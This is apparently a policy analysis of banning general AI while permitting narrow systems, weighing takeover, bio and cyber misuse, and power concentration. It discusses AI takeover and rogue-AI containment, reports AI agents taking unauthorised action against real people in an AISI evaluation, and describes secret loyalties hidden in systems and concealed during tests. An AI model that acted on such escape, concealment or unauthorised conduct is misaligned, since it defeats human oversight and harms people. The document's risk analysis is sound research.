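A general AI can choose where to attack, while the defenders must decide in advance which specialist systems to build. Suppose there are 20 known ways to cripple a country, and specialist defences make each 99% secure. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 defences hold is 82%. If there are also three ways that nobody anticipated, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance that no attack succeeds falls to 10%. Improving the 20 known defences to 99.9% would raise it only to 12%.

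This example understates the defenders' chances because it treats one successful attack as final. People can repair a power grid and learn from the first attack before the next one. Still, it shows why better narrow systems may not help much against an opponent that can look for weaknesses none of them covers. Human experts would have to cover those weaknesses, and they would think far more slowly than a superhuman AI.

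An attack may also take less work than defending against it. An attacker needs one flaw in a widely used program, while defenders have to find and fix the flaw, then get millions of owners to install the fix. Some hospitals and water companies run equipment that is decades old. A long ban would give governments time to replace it, but they might not spend the money if no attack came.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that such defences, if they worked, would protect people from a superintelligence controlled by a hostile state or a power-hungry company, as well as from one that nobody controls. With them in place, even an AI that anyone could download would no longer threaten humanity's survival. But if such defences are achievable, the case for a ban is much weaker, because they would also contain general AI if it were legal.

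### What the network-attack tests found

The best measurements of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models. It built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The Last Ones imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

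AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on shorter expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. These are all existing general models, so a breakout system would presumably do better.

The ranges are easier than a real attack on a prepared opponent. The networks are small and the model starts with access to them. AISI notes that the ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. If a monitoring program had a 5% chance of noticing each step, and these chances were independent, it would catch about 81% of 32-step attacks before they finished. A careful attacker would try to avoid the monitored steps, so the real figure could be lower. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges, which should show more clearly how much they reduce a model's success.

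Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of specialist defensive systems against a general attacker. AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding software flaws with recent models, but those models are general too. The evidence that AI helps defenders therefore applies much more to a freeze, which keeps such models, than to a rollback.

The ban might also deprive defenders of their most useful tool, a program that can find and repair flaws in any software. Such a program needs much of the ability of a superhuman coding system, which the ban would have to treat as general. Regulators could allow programs that check software against a specification, but most existing software has no specification, so somebody would have to write one.

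Even specialists who test such agents find them hard to contain. AISI disclosed that in one of its routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations.

### Last resorts

Governments might consider much more drastic measures against an AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which would be preferable if the AI were still in a few known places.

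One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages computers and power grids. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody can know without trying it how much equipment the pulse would destroy, and large data centres may be among the better shielded buildings. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The damage might also weaken people's ability to fight back more than it weakened the AI, particularly if the AI had shielded robots or backup copies.

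Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. However, the network has more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and private and satellite links, so Vermeer considers it impossible to physically disconnect all of it in any useful time. Disabling the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, because American organisations run most of its central servers. But a capable AI might manage without the names, which exist for people's convenience. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and governments would then have to remove it from infected computers without using the internet.

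The third option matters most here because it relies on tool AI, which Vermeer defines as narrow systems with little or no agency. One kind he considers, "digital vermin", would copy itself between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. The other, "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI and delete it.

A hunter/killer AI used against a rogue AI would have to be strong enough to beat an adaptable opponent and still remain under human control. Vermeer suspects that no system could do both. Restrictions that keep it safe may also make it lose. It would have a major advantage in computing power, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal capacity from scattered machines. That advantage would be especially large under a ban that kept legal chips in use.

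Even so, these programs would be hard to fit into a regime that allows only narrow systems. A hunter program that spreads by itself and invents new ways to break into computers is close to the autonomous hacking program that Aguirre considers dangerous even though it is narrow. Governments would need to develop it before a crisis, and an accident or theft could then cause the kind of attack it was meant to stop.

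Vermeer judges tool AI more likely to work than the other two options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, that countries should plan a joint response in advance, and that prevention is imperative. These findings apply to the worst case, in which the AI is everywhere and can survive without human maintenance, so they don't show that governments would fail against an AI they caught before it spread beyond its first data centre.

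### Whether a small lead counts for more

The AI Futures Project worries that a secret general AI could be more valuable in a world where nobody else has one. Under its Plan A, the supervised legal models would stay ahead of any secret project. If governments instead dismantled the chip supply, a project with 100,000 hidden chips might gain a strategic advantage. In the group's hypothetical 2040, talks about restarting AI development are still stuck, and a secret team has made training 10 to 100 times more efficient since 2030. The team could be a few years from automating AI research, and nobody else would have a comparable system to oppose it.

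At the research speed estimated earlier, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's computing would take ten years to get about ten months beyond the general models that existed when the ban began. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace applied, ten months of progress would let the secret system reliably complete cyber tasks about four times as long as those earlier models could.

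A fourfold increase from today's level would be serious but probably not decisive against the armed forces of the whole world. The lead could matter far more if the ban started late, because ten months might then be enough to automate AI research. After a rollback, the defenders would be even weaker, and a secret project could start ahead by keeping a copy of an old model. But a lead is decisive only if the system can also defeat human institutions, and today's models have not given anyone control of the world, even though many people lack access to the best of them.

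Critics of the AI Futures Project's argument reply that supervised development is more vulnerable to a secret project than dismantling is, because a secret AI would have fewer resources in a world with few chips. To win by the usual route, it would have to build robots, use them to build better ones, and then produce more computers and an army of drones. In a world with little advanced computing or robotics, other governments would notice and bomb the factories. Under Plan A, they argue, the robots, drones and giant data centres would already exist, and a slightly smarter secret AI might need to seize only a few percent of them.

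Supporters of this reply accept that it does not hold if an AI could invent weapons that a small team could make in a basement, because the AI would then not need visible industry. An efficient enough training method would cause a similar problem. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant asks what would keep a deal stable if the American and Chinese governments both knew how to build superintelligence cheaply and could each run it without the other knowing. Nobody in that exchange offers a good answer. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call a long shutdown a serious proposal that might even be better than Plan A.

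A narrow-only regime would fall between the two plans and could combine their disadvantages in stopping a rogue AI. It would keep many chips in use and could fill factories and armies with specialist robots, so a rogue AI could seize more than it could after dismantling. But the complying states would have no up-to-date general AI to help them stop it. Governments could reduce the danger by keeping people in direct control of weapons and factory robots, and by preventing anyone from commanding large numbers of them through a single network.

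States could also suspend the ban and build their own general AI, unless the chips had been dismantled. One million H100-equivalents at 50% utilisation would take about 12 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the largest known run of 2025. Preparing for the training would take much longer, because the ban would have scattered the research teams and limited work on new methods. Governments would also have little time to make the system safe, so they might create a second rogue AI while fighting the first.

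### How much takeover risk a breakout brings back

The table shows how much the risk depends on the defence. It changes only the probability, under a ban, of Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI takes power permanently after the first serious failures. It keeps his other figures and the 30% chance of breakout used earlier.

| Chance of permanent takeover after a serious failure under the ban | Takeover risk with the ban | Share of takeover risk the ban removes |
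|---|---|---|
| 20%: narrow defences and human control of industry help a great deal | 1.0% | 81% |
| 40%: no different from a world without a ban | 1.9% | 62.5% |
| 80%: the lack of other general AI leaves states nearly helpless | 3.9% | 25% |

A figure of 20% is plausible for an early system that people discover before it spreads, and 80% for a strongly superhuman one that no one controls. Neither the RAND analyses nor AISI's tests show which kind a breakout would produce, so 40% is a reasonable middle value.

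Good defences would also reduce takeover risk in a world without a ban. If hardened software and DNA screening halved the chance of permanent takeover in both worlds, the risk would fall from 5.1% to 2.6% without a ban and from 1.9% to 1.0% with one. The ban would still remove 62.5% of takeover risk, but that would be about 1.6 percentage points instead of 3.2.

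## Misuse that specialist systems still allow

A ban on general AI would protect less against misuse than against takeover. An AI would need broad abilities to take over, but a person misusing one supplies the goal, the judgement and the missing skills, so a tool that does one job very well may be enough. The ban's effect on misuse depends on how much of the danger comes from general assistants, which it would restrict, rather than specialist tools, which it would permit. The main concern is biological and cyber attacks, since mass persuasion matters more for concentration of power.

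### More people able to do harm, and worse harm

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) argues that general assistants and biological design tools create different dangers. General assistants such as ChatGPT mainly increase the number of people able to do harm. They explain published knowledge to people without training, help when an experiment fails and may eventually direct laboratory robots. Biological design tools, which developers train on data such as protein and gene sequences, mainly raise the maximum harm that experts could do. An expert might use one to create a pathogen more devastating than any that has evolved naturally. These tools could also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to governments. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, partly because they might have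 harmed friendly troops.

Biological design tools fit the definition of a narrow system. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Smith, Rose and colleagues describe AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable". A ban on general AI that left narrow systems legal would therefore mainly reduce the number of people able to do harm.

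Banning general assistants while specialist design tools stay legal may still prevent much of the misuse risk, because the effects of the two multiply. Suppose assistants triple the number of people who could carry out a biological attack, and design tools double the chance that an attack becomes a global catastrophe. Together they raise the risk sixfold. A ban that removed only the assistants would bring it down to twice the original level, a reduction of two thirds. More generally, if general AI multiplies misuse risk by u, removing it cuts the risk by 1 − 1/u. Specialist tools don't change this fraction if they multiply the risk by the same factor with and without a ban.

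### The laboratory trial

The best evidence on u for beginners comes from a randomised trial reported by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. About half could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Each person worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

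The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

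Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.6. If the true factor is 1.4, taking the models away would prevent about 30% of beginners' successes. It would prevent 62% if the factor is 2.6, and none if it is 0.74.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obstacles that a real attacker would face, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to carry out the whole process. Sandbrink suggests that assistants might also tempt more people to attempt such work by making it look more achievable. A trial of this kind can't measure that effect, because everyone in it has already agreed to try.

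General models have improved since then, but the newer evidence comes from tasks done on computers. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on tasks relevant to biosecurity. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the best models matched or outperformed PhD biologists on well-documented procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that needed biological creativity, and no model could automate the whole process.

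Good results on a computer don't necessarily carry over to the laboratory. The models in the trial had already done well on written biology tests, yet both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that AI agents still struggle with hands-on work, and that the near-term concern should be groups, especially well-funded ones, that can connect agents to automated laboratories. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers the most immediate misuse risk, but the most immediate risk isn't necessarily the one most likely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

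### Biological and chemical design tools

Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, counts 1,131 specialist tools in biology, from 76 countries. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) counts 1,107 and reports that almost as many came out in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

RAND and CLTR examined 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools for features that someone could misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of them as "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 as "Amber", meaning that each needs further assessment. Several of the Red tools can, for example, predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine developers need the same predictions, and they used protein models to make them during the Covid-19 pandemic. The ratings describe what a tool could contribute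 to an attack, not how likely an attack is.

An attacker with a dangerous design would usually still have to buy DNA, and many suppliers screen their orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used open-source AI to design more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems (heise online, *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*), and thousands of the variants passed.

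The researchers then helped update the screening software. In a second trial it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade site GlobalSpec. The variants were only computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would have worked as real proteins. A ban on general AI would have left both the design program and the screening software legal, because both are specialist systems.

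Chemistry has similar tools. Sandbrink cites work by Urbina and colleagues showing that an AI tool for drug discovery could also propose plausible new toxic chemicals. That tool would stay legal too, but chemicals do not spread from person to person, so a chemical attack is much less likely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### General agents that operate specialist tools

Sandbrink's distinction becomes less clear when a general agent uses specialist tools for its user. Many design tools are hard to operate because the user has to choose the right one, prepare the data, often write code and understand the output. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents based on language models and found that they could choose tools and carry out the first steps of using them. The researchers concluded that this could lower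 the expertise needed, though they did not establish that the agents could produce a dangerous design.

General agents might also help experts cause worse harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that agents could combine several tools and improve a design through repeated rounds of work. A state weapons programme might then need fewer scientists. Sandbrink writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret held back both the Soviet and Iraqi programmes.

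If the Forum is right, part of the danger from specialist tools depends on general AI, so a ban would address more of that danger than Sandbrink's distinction suggests. A rollback would take away the agents that Lee and colleagues tested, at least from people who obeyed it. Under a freeze, those agents would stay available, and users could connect them to better specialist tools each year.

Language models that developers have trained further on biological data are a borderline case. Sandbrink expects these could become the most powerful design tools. They would probably fail an inspector's retraining test for hidden general ability, and banning them would mean giving up some of the medical research the regime is supposed to protect.

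### Specialist hacking tools

A system for finding software vulnerabilities could be legal or illegal, depending on how much else it can do. A program that reads code and lists likely flaws has one bounded task, so it would count as narrow even if it found flaws that no human could. But if it could also write an attack on any system, choose targets and adapt to the defenders, it would need most of the skills of a superhuman coding system, which the ban has to treat as general. A program built on a general language model, like the Llama-based one, would probably count as general too.

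A legal tool that only lists software flaws would still be valuable to attackers, because attacks and repairs both start with knowing the flaws. An intelligence service or an experienced criminal group could write the attack itself, but an amateur could not. The ban would thus affect cyber misuse much as it would biological misuse, by taking help away from beginners and leaving powerful tools with experts. It would also stop the improvement of general agents that can carry an attack through a whole network, as some models already do in AISI's simulations.

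Defenders could use the same legal program, and a software company could run it on a product before releasing it, when attackers don't yet have the code. This advantage is smaller for old equipment whose owners rarely install updates. Regulators could let only approved companies use the most powerful versions, but those companies would have to protect them from theft, since a stolen copy would work just as well for a criminal.

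Cyber misuse probably deserves less weight than biological misuse in an estimate of catastrophic risk. To kill hundreds of millions of people, attackers would have to keep electricity, water or food supplies from working across many countries for a long time, while engineers tried to restore them. A pathogen can spread without further help from the attacker.

### Models that a ban cannot recall

A ban can't retrieve models that people have already downloaded. According to Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* suggests that the real gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, so it could be close to eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

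If a freeze began in January 2027 and these lags held, the open models left in circulation would be about as capable as the best closed models of May to September 2026. Today's open models are already about as capable as the models in the laboratory trial. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-5, which participants could use in the last weeks of the trial, scores 150.0, well within the margin of error. The index does not measure how well models help with laboratory work, but the scores suggest that whatever help the trial's models gave beginners is now permanently available. Sandbrink adds that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards.

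A small group with a few hundred thousand dollars could run such a model without a large data centre, and inspectors would not see what the group asked it. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so together they could hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

The three versions of the ban would treat this stock differently:

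- Under a superintelligence-only ban it would keep growing, because companies could go on publishing better general models.
- A freeze would stop the growth but leave the existing stock in use. The owners of closed models could still refuse dangerous requests and report suspicious users.
- A rollback would shut down the closed models and make it illegal to run the open ones. Most people would comply, and websites would remove their copies, but a person planning mass murder is unlikely to delete a file because the law requires it.

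A rollback would thus work best against closed models, which have the best safeguards, and least well against the models that suit an attacker best. Its main advantage over a freeze is that someone who had not kept a copy of a model would have to find one illegally and might be caught looking.

General models from before the ban would not improve much, while DNA screening, vaccines and software security could, so the old models might contribute less to misuse over a long ban. But specialist tools would also improve, and an old model might be able to operate the new tools if given their manuals.

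### Whether governments could license specialist tools

Supporters of a ban can reply that specialist tools are much easier to license than general assistants. Hundreds of millions of people use general assistants for many purposes, and a dangerous question may look like homework. A tool for designing viruses has far fewer users, and most of them work for universities or companies that can confirm who they are. Wrongly refusing someone a license would also do less harm, because the person would lose one research tool rather than an assistant they used all day.

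Some developers of biological tools already restrict who may use them or leave dangerous data out of training. A RAND report from August 2026 recommends protecting both the tools and the datasets behind them, and making weapon materials harder to obtain, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Controls on materials work regardless of which AI the attacker used.

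However, licensing comes too late for many existing tools. Zakaria reports that over 60% (at least 8) of the 13 tools in the highest category of concern are open source, so nobody can recall them. Many such tools also need only modest computing and public data, so the chip limits that would enforce a ban on general AI would not stop people from making more. Even the 57 most advanced tools come from 24 countries. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran an exercise about a fictional AI-assisted pandemic and found that existing security regimes are not equipped for such threats, though governments could intervene at several points.

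Licensing looks more promising for tools that don't exist yet. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when RAND and CLTR examined them, so the best tools of the 2030s will probably be new ones. Governments could require licences before anyone releases them. Existing tools would still be as dangerous as they are today.

A ban on general AI could make these licences more effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general agents may be able to reproduce a restricted tool from published papers, restore an ability that its developers removed or bypass its safeguards. Stronger agents would presumably be better at all three. Any benefit that licensing would provide without a ban should be counted in the baseline, and only the additional benefit should be credited to the ban.

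### How much misuse risk the ban covers

Let u again be the factor by which general AI would multiply misuse risk without a ban, and let v be the factor that remains when everyone subject to the ban obeys it, except criminals who use old copies. Coverage is then 1 − v/u.

The trial's 1.4 is a reasonable starting value for v under a freeze. Today's models are better than the trial's and can operate specialist tools, which makes 1.4 too low. But trained experts gain less from an assistant than beginners do, which makes it too high for misuse as a whole. For a rollback, 1.2 is a guess that allows for the copies that would survive.

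The value of u is harder to estimate because it depends on models that nobody has built. Future assistants would probably help beginners much more than assistants did in 2025. But states and expert groups, which are the most capable of causing a global catastrophe, need that help least. The table uses a range of 1.75 to 3 for u.

| General AI would multiply misuse risk by | Coverage of a freeze | Coverage of a rollback |
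|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 20% | 31% |
| 2.25 | 38% | 47% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% |

The overall range of 20% to 60% matches the earlier estimate for misuse, but a rollback covers only 7 to 11 points more than a freeze, a smaller gap than that estimate implied. With a baseline misuse risk of 3%, the middle row gives a reduction of 1.1 percentage points for a freeze and 1.4 for a rollback. Under a superintelligence-only ban, v would stay close to u and coverage might be 10% or less.

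The weak effect in the laboratory trial strengthens the case for a freeze. If existing models help attackers little, most of the added danger would come from future models, which a freeze would prevent. But if existing models already double misuse risk, a freeze covers only 11% in the middle row.

The ban's effect on specialist tools could change the result just as much. Companies that could no longer build better general models might put more money and computing into biology. If this raised the remaining misuse risk by a fifth, a freeze would cover 25% in the middle row instead of 38%. If the ban instead made possible a licensing system that cut the remaining risk by 30%, coverage would rise to 56%.

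## Concentration of power through narrow systems

AI might dangerously concentrate power by letting a ruler govern without the cooperation of many people, which rulers have always needed. Soldiers have had to follow orders, officials have had to run the ministries, and workers have had to produce goods and pay taxes, so a ruler could fall if enough of them refused. A ruler has to hold on to power every day, whereas a person who misuses AI to cause mass harm has to succeed only once.

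*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states do much of what they do for their citizens because they depend on their cooperation. Governments paid for schools when they needed skilled workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated armies. Even dictators need most people to go along with them. How much a ban on general AI would help therefore depends on whose cooperation a ruler could replace with narrow systems alone.

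### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar named three risk factors in their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups: AI systems loyal only to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

Any human army contains people who might refuse an illegal order. A leader could remove that obstacle by replacing soldiers and staff with systems that obey nobody else. Narrow systems could replace people in some military jobs. They would replace far fewer ministry officials, who answer letters, negotiate with other departments and deal with problems nobody foresaw. Today's general models can already do part of that work.

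Secret loyalties would allow a coup by someone who is not in charge. A developer or a foreign intelligence service could hide an instruction in a system that otherwise behaves normally. A general system could judge when to act, conceal its loyalty during tests and pass it on to the systems it helps to build. A narrow system could have only a cruder form of loyalty. For example, a drone controller could accept a new commander when it receives a certain code. But if one company supplied the software for a whole army, a single hidden code might be enough for a coup.

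Of the ways AI could concentrate power, exclusive access depends most on the AI being general. A few people at a company or in a government might control AI that could do the work of many thousands of planners, hackers and weapons researchers, while nobody else had anything comparable. A narrow hacking system could shut down a capital's telephones during a coup, but it could not plan the coup or run the country afterwards.

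A ban would therefore remove most of the danger from exclusive access and less of the danger from the two kinds of loyalty. Some of this benefit overlaps with the benefit of preventing AI takeover, because if a leader handed an army and a government to general AI, a misaligned system could keep the power for itself. An estimate should count the prevention of that disaster only once.

### Surveillance and protest in China

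Facial recognition is a narrow technology, and Chinese police already use it to control unrest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, measured how well it works. They used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, political demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police or other security agencies bought from one of China's 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

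Police buy more AI after unrest, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. When there is unrest elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it spreads to a given place. The researchers tested whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect where police had already bought more AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools. Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol, so local governments needed fewer officers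 on the street who might refuse an order.

The main estimate is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. No one controls the weather, but the police chose where to install the technology, so other differences between places could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI, and reducing local protest falls far short of making a government's rule permanent. Still, the systems they studied are at least six years old, and every version of the ban would let companies keep improving them. The technology also spreads, since companies became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning a security contract that followed unrest.

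General models would add the ability to read what people write. Suppose 100 million adults each send 50 messages a day and a censor needs five seconds for each message. Reading everything would take about 870,000 censors working eight-hour shifts. A language model could replace nearly all of them, but a narrow program that flagged one message in 200 for human review would also reduce the number needed to about 4,300. The narrow program would miss more irony and coded language than a general model, which might not matter much to a government that mainly wants people to be afraid of writing anything critical.

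### Soldiers who might refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power. They failed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused an order to storm the Russian parliament building, which armed drones would have carried out.

Guarding a building, patrolling a street, following a suspect and firing on a crowd are bounded tasks that specialist machines could eventually do. The rest of an occupying force's work is harder to automate, including searching homes, questioning prisoners, deciding which neighbours are lying and repairing the drones. A government limited to narrow systems would still need people for this work.

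A ruler with narrow AI systems might not need many soldiers and police. Suppose the ruler would otherwise need 20 for every 1,000 inhabitants, or a million in a country of 50 million. If machines let each of them do the work of ten, the ruler needs 100,000, and a force that large would still include many people with doubts. If each does the work of a hundred, the ruler needs only 10,000 and could choose them from loyal supporters and pay them well.

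If a coup needs ten commanders and each independently has a 70% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is about 3%. If automated weapons reduce the number of commanders needed to three, the chance rises to about 34%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and a coup that needs ten would probably have a better than 3% chance. Even so, partial automation could remove much of the protection that comes from needing many people's consent.

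These ratios are guesses. Armies have used drones extensively against other armies, which is poor evidence of how well drones could control a city. Governments could also keep the protection by law, for instance by requiring several officers from different services to approve any use of automated weapons inside the country. Negotiators would have to add such a rule to a ban on general AI, and the governments most likely to turn weapons on their own people would be the least willing to accept it.

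### Economic dominance

Money could also free a ruler or a company from depending on others, but a superhuman narrow system can earn only what its field is worth. A trading program profits from other traders' mistakes. As its trades get larger, they move prices against it, and the traders who keep losing to it leave the market. A superhuman logistics system would cut its owner's costs, but rivals would still have warehouses, trucks and customers. A company with the best drug-design program would still have to run clinical trials, and its patents would expire. Even if the company made every drug sale in the world, its revenue would be only one or two percent of world output.

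General AI could bring in far more money than narrow systems. Kulveit and colleagues note that for over a century, about 60% of American output has gone to pay for human labour. If only one company could sell a replacement for most workers, it would be competing for that 60%. It could also copy its AI workers by paying for more computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train.

A ban would thus prevent most of the risk of economic dominance, with two exceptions. First, one company might own the best specialist systems in dozens of fields, so that small advantages added up. Competition authorities know how to deal with this, unless the company has become too powerful for them. Second, a state might use specialist AI to get far ahead in a field that everyone else depends on, such as making chips or weapons. It could then refuse to supply its rivals, and its lead might last.

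### Persuasion

Rulers can also keep power by changing what people believe. The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by researchers at AISI, Oxford and other universities. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders tried to change participants' minds in text conversations, mostly about British political issues.

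The human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinion by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group of humans. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

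The advantage came from speed and volume. The models wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

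Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift that AI had caused had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that reached a fifth of voters just before an election might move average opinion by about 2.6 points, but by only 0.4 points if it took place many months earlier. Even 2.6 points is a high estimate, because the participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes in conversation. A government that controlled the chatbots people use every day could get their attention more easily and repeat the message before the effect wore off.

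All the models in these experiments, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were general, and only a rollback of existing models would ban them. Stopping further progress would reduce their advantage little, because they won by writing quickly rather than by reasoning better than any human. A developer also couldn't easily build a narrow substitute, because a system that can argue about any policy has to know something about most subjects.

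It is less clear who would gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that large companies, campaigns and states could benefit most if they have the best access. Even with equal access for everyone, AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. A freeze would at least stop any supplier from getting much further ahead.

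### Gradual loss of human influence

People could also lose control of their societies without anyone trying to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI supplies the labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't. The losses then reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion. In the end people might be unable to secure even food and energy.

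The argument relies heavily on AI being general. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could compete with people at nearly every cognitive task, including new ones. Allowing only narrow systems would restore the older pattern, since someone would have to build a separate narrow system for each new task, and people could do the work in the meantime.

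Narrow systems could still automate much of the economy, one field at a time. If they took over 3% of the remaining human tasks each year, people would still do 54% of today's tasks after 20 years but only 22% after 50. New kinds of work would slow the decline. But having tasks left does not guarantee good wages. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete. A ban might keep the economy in the early stages for longer.

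Other parts of the argument don't depend on general AI. Recommendation systems can already hold people's attention at the expense of their interests, and better narrow systems would do it more effectively. Young people may stop learning a skill once they expect a machine to be able to do it, even before the machine exists. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing automated industries would have less reason to care what its citizens want.

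Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would drift this way without resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the drift and omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and changes in public attitudes. People respond to what they think AI means for them, and may do so early. He worries that expecting advanced AI could cause severe upheaval before the AI arrives.

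Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They expect resistance to weaken because AI would also change the culture and politics through which people resist. Neither they nor Jedlička give probabilities, and he presents his historical examples only as aids to thinking. But his criticism is stronger if only narrow systems are legal, because workers who are still needed can strike. An international ban would itself be the kind of collective response he has in mind. If such responses are likely anyway, the risk of gradual decline is lower to begin with, and there is less of it for a ban to remove.

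### Power in the hands of the enforcers

A ban would prevent any one actor from owning a superintelligence, but it would also create a powerful authority. The MIRI draft would give its executive council power over chips, training runs and researchers. Scher and colleagues require only a few governments to approve changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly. That also means few governments could stop the council from misusing its power.

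Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current path carries more. A race could end with one company or government in sole control of the most powerful technology ever built, whereas the council would only stop others from building it. The council's two leading members are also rivals, and each could block the other. At first, the authority would closely monitor few people. Even if it monitored all 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, that would be fewer than one person in 100,000 worldwide.

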